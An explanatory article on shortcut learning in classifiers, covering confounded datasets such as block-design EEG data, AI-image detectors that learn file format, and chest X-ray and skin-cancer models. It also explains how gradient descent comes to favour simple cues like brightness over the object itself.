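The best of eight classifiers was right 7.0% of the time, against 2.5% for guessing. Two others scored about 5%. EEG-ChannelNet, which had scored 48.8% on the block data, scored 2.5%. EEG therefore contains some information about the object, but these methods can extract very little. The experiment had only one participant, and each run lasted 20 minutes, so the complaint about attention still has some merit. But the average response to a picture appearing was clear in all 100 runs, which suggests that the participant kept looking.

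Both sides now agree that drift inflated the original result, and both got chance accuracy with true labels when they recorded a few dozen pictures per class in random order. They still disagree about the roughly 50% accuracy on filtered block data. *Confounds in the Data* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues) argues that the newer network does nothing to remove the confounding. *Rebuttal to 'Comments on "Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning"'* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2024) dismisses a further evaluation of that network as ineffective and unfair.

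Somebody who has seen 20 dogs in a row may well be thinking about dogs, and that state might be detectable, but nobody can separate it from the time of recording in the original data, which has no dogs outside the dog block. The critics have the stronger case, because neither group has come anywhere near 50% in random order. Most of the tests against the block design come from one group at Purdue University, but the reply's decoding also failed in random order, which supports their findings. Other researchers have largely moved on from the block design. *NeuroBridge* (2025) describes results from the block-design dataset as subject to further scrutiny and randomised collections as the essential benchmarks, and *Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026) cites the inflated block-design results as a reason to test on objects absent from training.

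*Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examines another dataset with the same design, in which people wrote all the examples of one letter in the same part of the session. Most of a classifier's mistakes were between neighbouring letters of the alphabet, such as "f" and "g". If people wrote the letters in alphabetical order, a classifier that had learned the time of recording would make this kind of mistake.

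Random order does not prevent every such problem. In *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025) studied a dataset in which ten people each saw the same 72 pictures 72 times. Of 19 papers that used it, 18 tested their classifiers on responses to pictures that had also appeared in training, so a classifier could learn the response to each picture instead of anything common to its category. Kilgallen and colleagues estimate that this raised accuracy by between 4.46% and 7.42%. Classifiers tested this way could even "decode" made-up categories that grouped the pictures arbitrarily.

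### Route 2: classes come from different sources

label ← source → camera → photograph

Suppose the vehicle team takes no photographs itself. It gets most of its vehicle pictures from a motoring club and most of its empty scenes from a walking club, and each club uses a different model of camera.

| | Motoring club's camera | Walking club's camera |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 475 | 25 |
| No vehicle | 25 | 475 |

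The club is again a common cause, because it influences both what a photograph is likely to show and which camera took it. Sources usually differ in many ways. The walkers may also crop their pictures differently, go out in different seasons and add a watermark, and a model can use any of these differences. *Navigating Shortcuts* gives the example of a dataset in which only the waterbird pictures have a photographer's signature. A real example is the extended PlantVillage dataset, where some classes have only laboratory images and others only field images. Medical datasets can have the same fault when the sick patients come from one hospital and the healthy ones from another.

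### Route 3: the suspected label decides how the example is recorded

vehicle → observer's suspicion → long lens → photograph

Suppose a ranger photographs 1,000 clearings, 500 of which contain a vehicle. When she thinks she sees a vehicle, she uses a long lens to get a closer view. Otherwise, she uses a wide lens. She notices 475 of the 500 vehicles and mistakenly thinks she sees one in 25 of the 500 empty clearings.

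| | Long lens | Wide lens |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 475 | 25 |
| No vehicle | 25 | 475 |

This association arises because the vehicle affects the recording through the ranger's judgment, not because the two share a common cause. A model that recognises the lens scores 95% because it reproduces her opinion. It will keep that score as long as she takes the pictures, but it adds nothing to what she already knew. If the team installs it on fixed cameras that all have the same lens, it will give the same answer every time and be right about half the time if the two classes are equally common. Doctors create a similar association when they order a different scan for patients they are worried about.

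The diagram changes if the team copies its labels from the ranger's notes instead of checking the pictures. Her suspicion then becomes a common cause of both the label and the lens. All 500 photographs labelled "vehicle" would be taken with the long lens and all 500 labelled "no vehicle" with the wide one, so the dataset would be fully confounded. The lens rule would match every label, including the 50 wrong ones.

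### Route 4: selection after capture

vehicle → kept in the dataset ← weather

Now suppose the photographers take 500 pictures of each combination of subject and weather, 2,000 in all. An editor then picks the most attractive ones, preferring vehicles in sunshine and empty landscapes under dark clouds.

| | Sunny | Cloudy |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | kept 475 of 500 | kept 25 of 500 |
| No vehicle | kept 25 of 500 | kept 475 of 500 |

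Weather and vehicles were unrelated in the 2,000 pictures but are closely associated in the 1,000 that remain. The association appears because both affect whether a picture stays in the dataset, even though neither affects the other and they have no common cause. In causal analysis, a variable that two others both affect, such as whether a picture stays, is called a *collider*.

Not every filter has this effect. One measure of association in a two-by-two table is the odds ratio, which here is the product of the sunny vehicles and the cloudy empty scenes, divided by the product of the other two cells. It equals 1 when weather and vehicles are unrelated. Selection multiplies it by the same ratio of the shares kept:

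(0.95 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.05) = 361

If the editor had instead thrown out 80% of all cloudy pictures, whatever they showed, the factor would have been (1 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 1) = 1. The dataset would have had fewer cloudy pictures but no association between cloud and vehicles. A filter creates an association only if the effect of weather on removal differs between labels.

*Navigating Shortcuts* attributes all sampling-induced correlations to selection bias, in the broad sense that the sample was not drawn at random from the world. The ranger's photographs also fit this description, but she discarded none, so restoring discarded pictures would not help her.

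### Route 5: classes pass through different file processing

label → file format and size → traces in the pixels

Detectors of AI-generated images are prone to this problem, because cameras and image generators tend to produce different kinds of file. Real photographs collected from the web are usually JPEGs, while researchers often save a generator's output as PNG files, which store every pixel exactly. A small training set might look like this:

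| | JPEG | PNG |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 500 | 0 |
| Generated image | 0 | 500 |

JPEG compression leaves traces in the pixels that remain even when the file extension is hidden. It divides a picture into squares of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each square as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some fixed step. If the step is 10, strengths of 47 and 12 become 50 and 10. When a program opens the file, the strengths still cluster around multiples of 10, whereas in an uncompressed picture they can take any value. A network can learn to detect this regularity without learning anything about how generators produce images.

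Image size can also reveal the label, even though many networks take inputs of a fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a picture from 1,024 pixels across to 224 affects its fine detail differently from shrinking one from 256.

Grommelt and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found both differences in GenImage, a large public dataset for training such detectors, and showed that detectors trained on it used compression and size. GenImage's real pictures come from ImageNet and are JPEGs of many sizes, while its generated pictures are PNGs in a few fixed sizes. After the researchers removed both differences from the data, detectors were much more robust to JPEG compression, and the accuracy of two standard networks on images from generators absent from training rose by more than 11 percentage points.

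One likely reason accuracy rose when the networks lost a useful clue is that different generators produce pictures of different sizes. A detector that has learned to call 512-pixel pictures fake has the wrong rule for a generator that makes 256-pixel ones. Holding out a generator, which is a grouped split, is less likely to expose a reliance on file format, because the new generator's pictures are PNGs too. If somebody uploads a generated picture to a website that converts it to JPEG, the detector may take it for a photograph.

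Matching real and generated pictures more closely can reintroduce a difference between them in another form. Some researchers pass each real photograph through a generator that reconstructs it, so that both versions show the same scene at the same size. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (Chen et al., 2025) found that the reconstructions contained more fine detail than the originals, possibly because the generator had filled in what JPEG compression removed. A detector could still separate the two by their compression history.

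### Why the type of link matters for the repair

| How the association arises | Common cause | What would break the link |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions | The schedule | Every class in every session, in random order |
| Separate sources | The source | The same mix of classes from every source |
| Suspicion decides the recording | None, unless suspicion also sets the label | One recording procedure for every case |
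| Selection after capture | None | The discarded examples, or weights that stand in for them |
| Different file processing | None, if the label decides the processing | The same processing for every file |

Randomizing the order of sessions works because it stops the schedule from influencing the label. It would not help with the ranger, who would still use the long lens whenever she suspected a vehicle, regardless of the order in which she visited the clearings. It also would not help with the editor, whose photographers had already balanced their pictures perfectly.

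When a common cause links recording conditions to labels, a team that has recorded that cause can sometimes compare examples that share the same value of it. If both clubs sent some pictures of vehicles and some of empty scenes, the team can compare the two kinds within one club, where the camera no longer distinguishes them. This is impossible for the EEG blocks because each block contains only one class.

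Selection allows a different correction if the team knows what share of each cell the editor kept. The team can weight each remaining photograph by the inverse of that share, so a sunny vehicle counts 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, times and a cloudy one counts 1 / 0.05, or 20, times. The weighted total in every cell is then 500, as it was before the selection. But 25 photographs have to represent all 500 cloudy vehicles, and weighting would not work if the editor had kept none.

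A fault in file processing is often the easiest to repair, because the team can process the files again without taking new photographs. But saving a JPEG as a PNG doesn't undo the rounding from compression, so the team has to either reprocess the uncompressed originals or compress the other class to match.

A dataset can also have several of these faults at once. In GenImage, the real photographs differ from the generated images in both source and format, so compressing every picture the same way would not remove any differences in subject and composition.

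## What has this done to medical image models?

Neural networks that read X-rays can score well by recognising the hospital, scanner or dataset an image came from. Much of that accuracy disappears when these no longer correlate with the diagnosis. Medicine has the best measurements of the problem because hospitals record where, when and on which machine each image was taken, and usually what the patient turned out to have. The most detailed studies date from 2018 to 2020 and tested the networks of that time. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that ordinary training can still produce shortcuts in medical images, but it provides little evidence of how often products in clinical use depend on them.

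### Pneumonia at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The dataset contained 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| Source | X-rays | Patients | Mean age | Labelled as pneumonia |
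|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 46.9 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63.2 | 34.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 3,683 | 49.6 | 1.0% |

The high rate at Mount Sinai has at least two likely causes. Most of its images came from portable machines, which staff take to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its labeling standard was also looser than at the other two sites. Software labeled the images using radiologists' written reports, and it counted an image as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

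The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC. AUC is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
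| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The pooled test is easier because many of its comparisons are between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and a network can get those right by recognising the hospital. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pool came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of about (0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule, which ignores the image itself, and it scored 0.861.

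The pooled network's score fell from 0.931 internally to 0.815 at Indiana, but the networks trained at a single hospital did no better there. Pooling made the internal score misleading without clearly making the network worse at a new hospital. It may even have helped, although Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. With so few cases, the smaller drops that the single-hospital networks showed at Indiana could be due to chance.

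A separate network, trained to identify the hospital an image came from, was correct on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

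Using images from only one hospital would not have solved the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network classified all 6,254 test images correctly as portable X-rays taken on the wards or in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they later looked at the images.

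A network that can recognise the hospital may not use it to detect pneumonia. To test this, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Pooled test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
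| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is the best evidence in the study because the researchers changed only the association. When the rates were equal, the hospital gave no clue to the diagnosis, and the two scores were almost the same. As the rates moved apart, the internal score rose and the gap grew to as much as 0.258. In the top row, the hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76, so the network there probably combined the hospital with visible features of the lungs.

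Most of that gap comes from the rise in the pooled score. The fall at Indiana, from 0.732 to 0.641, is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. The experiment shows that unequal rates inflate internal test scores, but only suggests that they also make the network perform worse elsewhere.

### Hip fractures and the request form

Some of the same researchers then looked for shortcuts inside a single hospital system. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai. Fractures appeared in 3% of the X-rays. They trained models on these images to predict whether there was a fracture, along with 19 other facts about the patient and the examination.

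All 20 models did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for predicting the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.78 for the fracture. Whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority could be predicted about as well as the fracture, with an AUC of 0.79.

Facts about the examination, such as the department, the scanner and the priority of the order, were more informative than the image for predicting fractures. A model given only these facts reached an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the result.

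Badgeley and colleagues next tested whether the image model depended on such facts. They kept the 207 fracture images in the test set and used four methods to choose a similar number of non-fracture images. For the matched sets, they looked for the non-fracture image most similar to each fracture image in patient and examination characteristics.

| How they chose the images without fractures | AUC |
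|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on scanner, department, priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from guessing (the interval is 0.46 to 0.58), so the model had learned almost nothing that could separate a fracture from a healthy hip once the circumstances were alike. Matching on age and sex alone, which is more usual, would have missed this. Like a crossed design, matching makes the scanner about as common among fractures as among healthy hips, but the researchers matched only the test data. The third row involves recent falls, which any doctor would want to know about, and only the fourth concerns how the hospital made the image.

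This model was also unusually likely to rely on a shortcut. Badgeley and colleagues took a network trained on everyday photographs and retrained only its final step. They shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, then summarised it in ten numbers chosen to capture the largest differences between images. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers, while a thin fracture line would probably have little effect on any of them. They made these simplifications to compare many models quickly, and they had only 572 fractures to train on.

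They ran the same check on a better detector, which Gale and colleagues had built in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 on both randomly chosen and fully matched images. That detector had twice as many training images, and 12% of them showed fractures. It first located the hip joint, then examined only that part of the picture at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. All its patients came from emergency departments, so the way staff handled them may have varied less. The check was less demanding because the Australian data had fewer variables to match on, but with a matched AUC of 0.99, the detector can have relied very little on the variables that were available. No one has established which difference between the two projects mattered most.

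### COVID-19 and two collections

The hospital and the diagnosis were only partly associated in the pneumonia data. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published detectors trained on fully confounded data, with all the positive X-rays from one collection and all the negative ones from another.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a detector of this kind. Their positive images were 408 X-rays from 262 patients, which other researchers had gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. Their negative images were the same 112,120 NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues had used. The detector did well on held-out images from these collections but lost half its predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain.

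They expected the Valencia images to make better training data because both labels came from one region and one research team had published them. But a detector trained on these images also did well on its own dataset and badly on the other. The Valencia data had the same fault, since its positive and negative images came from different sources. The 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals, while the 96,270 negative ones came from a single hospital and an earlier collection.

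A fall in performance can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked two. Simpler models showed the same gap, so the size of the network did not explain it. The task might also have differed, because journal images probably show obvious disease, whereas a patient in Valencia could test positive with normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when they counted the Valencia images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

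They then edited X-rays to see which details changed the detector's answer. In one pair of images, they swapped the small markers that show left and right. The detector's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image, which now had a marker typical of the positive collection, rose about a million times. The odds for the positive image fell by a factor of about 280. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, raised the odds about 700 times. These factors come from individual images and are not averages, but a detector that looked only at the lungs would hardly have responded to these edits.

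The X-rays also contained real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones. The network made the lungs more opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the markers and the edges of the images.

The half of the performance that remained in the external test may also have come partly from shortcuts. Patients were positioned differently for positive and negative images in both datasets, so a detector that relied on position rather than signs of disease could still do well on the external test. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front, about equally well in both datasets.

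DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease. This assumes that shortcuts explain all of the lost half, which their two checks make likely but do not prove. A drop on new data is weak evidence of a shortcut by itself. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on X-rays from one institution and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which covered a longer period. Changes in the patients or the disease could cause such a drop without any shortcut. The marker experiment is stronger evidence because only the marker changed.

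The choice of dataset seems to matter a good deal. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a check of four COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. The differences appeared in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in the other three, which medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, since the researchers checked only for the kinds of difference they had thought of. Developers who tried to detect COVID-19 from recorded coughs had similar trouble, which is discussed later.

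### Surgical ink

Hardly anyone would defend a COVID-19 detector that relies on the markers on an X-ray. Whether a model should use surgical ink is less clear, because a doctor may have put it there for a reason related to the diagnosis.

Dermatologists sometimes mark the skin beside a mole with a violet pen, for example before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how these marks affect a network that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They used three sets of images with 130 lesions in each, and a commercial network that they note was approved as a medical device in Europe. The network gave harmless moles higher melanoma scores when there was ink beside them, and so raised more false alarms. A plausible explanation is that marked lesions in its training images were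 more often melanomas.

On one view, the ink is an artefact. It is not part of the lesion and does not make a mole malignant, yet it could lead to an unnecessary operation.

Branwen takes the other side in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which treats dataset bias as real but exaggerated. A doctor who marks a mole in ink has usually seen something worrying about it, so a network that uses the ink may be using good evidence wherever doctors mark lesions in the same way. The same applies to a ruler in the picture, if doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them.

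The false alarms don't refute this, because they show only that ink raises the network's score, which Branwen accepts. Whether the higher score is justified depends on how often doctors at a particular clinic mark melanomas compared with harmless moles, and the false alarms don't measure that.

*Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* (2021) left ink-marked images in its data because every lesion was a melanoma that needed removal, so ink could not help a model separate melanomas from harmless moles. But the task was to distinguish melanomas that had grown into deeper skin from those that had not. The paper acknowledges that doctors might outline the thicker, more suspicious-looking ones more often, which could still make ink a clue to invasion.

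### When is a recording condition legitimate evidence?

The association between ink and melanoma has to hold where people will use the model. Suppose the doctors at one clinic mark 60% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles with ink. Ink then multiplies the odds of melanoma by 0.60 / 0.20 = 3, so a network that has learned this should give marked moles a higher score. At a second clinic, a nurse marks every mole before photographing it. Ink there leaves the odds unchanged, but the same network would still triple them for every patient.

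A clinic can measure its own figure by recording which lesions have ink in a run of consecutive patients and comparing those records with the laboratory's results. It would need to do this separately for different doctors and repeat it from time to time, because habits change. Using the network might also change them, since doctors who learn that ink raises the score may stop using the pen, or start using it to make sure that somebody takes a second look.

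An association can hold across hospitals and still be useless for diagnosis. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the chest and a lung collapses. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, and many of the NIH images labelled as pneumothorax show one. A network could learn to detect the tube and do well at any hospital, since hospitals everywhere use tubes. In an emergency department, it could then miss untreated patients, who are the only ones not already diagnosed.

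It also matters what the model is for. Badgeley and colleagues distinguish a model that makes the decision alone from one that advises a doctor. In their view, the first can benefit from any information about the patient or the hospital, and it doesn't matter whether anybody knows. This is too generous, since the association might still change, and nobody would check one they didn't know about. When a model advises a doctor, the doctor already has much of that information, and will count it twice if they treat the model's score as independent evidence.

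The ranger who photographed 1,000 clearings, using a long lens wherever she suspected a vehicle, shows how much this can matter. When she suspects a vehicle, she is right 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. If she treats the agreement of a model that recognises the lens as a second, independent opinion, she will multiply 19 by 19 and get odds of 361 to 1, or 99.7%. The probability is still 95%, because the model is only detecting her choice of lens.

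The vehicle rule is less accurate, at 90%, but it would help her more. Its answers would differ from hers on about 140 of the 1,000 clearings, including 45 of the 50 she got wrong, and she could recheck those clearings. The lens model's answers would always match hers, so it could not help her find any of her mistakes.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated this kind of double counting with their hip X-rays. Patient facts alone, such as age and recent falls, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.79. Combining them with the image model's score as though the two were independent raised the AUC to 0.84. A model that accounted for the overlap reached 0.86, so double counting lost some of the benefit. But AUC depends only on the order of the patients, so it would not reveal the ranger's problem, in which the order stays the same and the confidence is much too high.

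The deciding experiment for surgical ink would compare doctors working alone with doctors using the network, on the same patients, once with the ink visible to the network and once with it cropped out. If the doctors improved just as much with the cropped images, the ink had added only information they already had. A simpler check is to measure the network's performance separately on marked and unmarked lesions, as Zech and colleagues did with their two hospitals. The unmarked melanomas matter most, because they include any that the doctor did not find worrying, and a network that relies on ink will tend to give them low scores.

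Branwen's argument is therefore reasonable for a network that sorts photographs sent in by other clinics, provided that those clinics use ink consistently, because the network passes on a concern that the specialist receiving them might not know about. The argument is weak for a network that advises the doctor who drew the mark. For an app that people use at home, where nobody has marked anything, the ink can only have interfered with training.

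### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In most recent studies, researchers created the association themselves so that they could control its strength. The main medical test in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) used 100,014 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection. The task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading clue was the patient's sex. The more closely sex and diagnosis were associated in training, the more the networks relied on sex. Methods designed to prevent this improved results over ordinary training when the association was strong.

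Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, used the same diagnosis and clue, and added brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. They compared the parts of the image that influenced a diagnostic network with those that influenced a network trained to recognise sex. Their measures of this overlap tracked the strength of the association between sex and diagnosis in the training data.

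Both results agree with the five hospital mixtures from 2018 and suggest that newer training methods have not removed the problem by default. But sex is a characteristic of the patient rather than a recording condition, and the researchers chose the networks and data for an experiment and did not test products that hospitals use. Whether large pathology models pretrained on many collections of tissue slides still pick up the source of a slide is a separate question, covered later.

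Skin-cancer models look better in clinical trials. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 prospective studies with more than 2,500 patients in total. The models found 80.9% of melanomas and correctly cleared 75.6% of other lesions, compared with 78.6% and 75.2% for dermatologists. If shortcuts had ruined these models, they would not have performed as well as specialists on new patients.

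Most of the studies had a high risk of bias, though, mainly because they included only lesions already suspected of being melanoma. The models' accuracy could be quite different on moles that no doctor had picked out. Only one of the 11 studies contributed figures for dermatologists working with a model. These dermatologists found 91.9% of melanomas and cleared 83.7% of other lesions, which is better than either pooled result, but the pooled results come largely from other patients. The figures also do not show whether ink contributed to any of the models' scores.

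## Why does training choose the recording condition when the object is visible too?

Training can favour a recording condition for two reasons that people often confuse. The condition may be better evidence than the object in the collected data, so that even an ideal learner would use it. Or it may only be easier to learn, so that a network relies on it even though the object would predict the label more accurately. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists both reasons. Clearer photographs would help if the vehicles are too hard to see, but they may do little if the network never learns to detect vehicles.

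### When brightness is the better evidence

In the thousand photographs, brightness points to the right label 95% of the time and the vehicle cue (whether a vehicle seems to be there) 90% of the time. A convenient way to combine such evidence is to turn each percentage into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of being right:

brightness: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

vehicle: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20

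If the two cues err independently given the label, their log-odds add. Suppose a cloudy photograph seems to show a vehicle. The log-odds of "vehicle" are 2.20 − 2.94, or about −0.75, which is odds of 19 to 9 against, so the best answer is "no vehicle". For a sunny photograph that seems empty, the signs reverse and the best answer is "vehicle". An ideal learner therefore follows brightness whenever the cues disagree, and gives the same answers as the brightness rule on every photograph. The vehicle cue changes only the learner's confidence, which is 99.4% when the cues agree and 68% when they don't.

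On average, the cues would be right and wrong on these numbers of photographs:

| | Vehicle cue right | Vehicle cue wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness right | 855 | 95 |
| Brightness wrong | 45 | 5 |

The cues disagree on 140 photographs. Brightness is right on 95 of them and the vehicle cue on the other 45, so a learner that followed the vehicle cue instead would get 50 fewer correct answers. Even perfect optimisation would therefore produce a shortcut here. The same is true of the coloured digits described earlier.

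This explanation has a limit, because a vehicle is easier to see in some photographs than in others. Suppose the view is perfectly clear in 800 photographs and useless in the other 200, where the vehicle cue is right half the time. The vehicle cue is still right 90% of the time overall. An ideal learner that could tell a clear view from a poor one would use the vehicle in the 800 and the weather in the 200, and score 99%. If the association between weather and vehicles reversed, this learner would still score 81%, whereas the brightness rule would score 5%. The weather being the more reliable cue overall can explain why a model guesses from it when a van is half hidden, but not why the model misses a van in full view.

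Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, make the same point with continuous features. In their example, an ideal classifier uses the spurious feature only because the intended one is noisy, and stops using it as the noise shrinks to zero. They note that real networks still fail on tasks where the object's shape fully determines the label.

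### A simple cue can beat a perfect one

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that ease of learning matters. "Simplicity bias" is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. The paper measures a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that cue. The simple cue was a number that tended to be positive for one label and negative for the other, so one piece was enough. The complex cues were numbers whose labels alternated across seven bands of values, so the boundary needed six pieces.

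In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, a simple cue predicted the label 95% of the time, while each complex cue predicted it every time. Networks trained on the complex cues alone reached 100% accuracy on new examples, so they had enough data and capacity to learn them. When the simple cue was added, test accuracy fell to about 95%. Scrambling the simple cue then reduced accuracy to chance, because the networks had ignored all the complex cues. Trying many different training settings did not help.

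Training selects the brightness rule for the vehicle photographs because it is more accurate on them. These networks lost five percentage points of accuracy on the same kind of data they had trained on.

Shah and colleagues also built a version with pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks used the digit to classify these images perfectly, and randomly replacing the photographs did not change their answers. Given only the photographs, one of these networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy. The pictures therefore show which cue training favours, but using the digit was not a mistake, because the dataset is fully confounded. Only the results on the artificial numbers show training choosing a worse rule, and Shah and colleagues describe the wider relevance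 of their results as a conjecture.

### How gradient descent gets there

From here on, suppose every vehicle is in plain view, so the vehicle rule would score 100%, while brightness still scores 95%. Networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the labels.

At the start of training, the network gives every photograph a probability of about 50%, and all the photographs influence the weights equally. Suppose a simple model has one weight for each of 10,000 pixels. Sunshine brightens every pixel, so the photographs of sunny vehicles change all 10,000 weights in the same direction. A van might cover only 500 pixels. Even if every van were the same colour and parked in the same spot, its contribution to the score would grow about a twentieth as fast, because it would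 sum 500 small changes instead of 10,000. Real vans differ in colour and position, so many of their effects on the weights cancel out. The model therefore initially learns faster from a feature that varies strongly and in the same way across many pictures.

Detecting a vehicle also takes a more complicated function than measuring brightness. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) summarises several studies in which networks learned simple functions before complex ones, including slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones.

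As the network gets better at using brightness, the pushes shrink. With the usual logistic loss, a photograph pushes in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. At first this is 0.5 for each photograph, or 500 in total, all in favour of using the vehicle. Once the network has learned that brightness is right 95% of the time, the 950 photographs that fit the pattern push with 0.05 each and the 50 exceptions with 0.95 each:

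950 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 + 47.5 = 95

Less than a fifth of the original push is left, and half of that comes from the 50 photographs in the minority cells. A fully confounded dataset would have no such photographs, so the push could fall towards zero before the network learned anything about vehicles.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for cases of this effect in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives an example with two classes of points on a plane. A small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates when no straight line could separate the classes. After the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line was enough, the network barely used one of the coordinates. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies for overfitting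 did not correct this.

### How slowly the exceptions correct the weights

A model with two weights can show how much the minority cells affect what a model learns. Let the vehicle feature be +1 if there is a vehicle and −1 if not, and the brightness feature +1 for sun and −1 for cloud. These values give four possible points, the same arrangement that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse. The model's score is *v* times the vehicle feature plus *b* times the brightness feature, where *v* and *b* are the weights, and a positive score means "vehicle". The two features are equally large and equally simple, so any reliance on brightness must have another cause.

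The 950 typical photographs have a margin of *v* + *b*, meaning the score in favour of the right label. The 50 exceptions have a margin of *v* − *b*. With an exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic one but makes the algebra easier, the average loss is:

0.95 e^−(*v* + *b*) + 0.05 e^−(*v* − *b*)

If both weights start at zero and the steps are very small, the solution after training time *t* (the number of steps times their size) is:

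*v* + *b* = ln(1 + 1.9*t*)

*v* − *b* = ln(1 + 0.1*t*)

| Training time | Vehicle weight | Brightness weight | Brightness / vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

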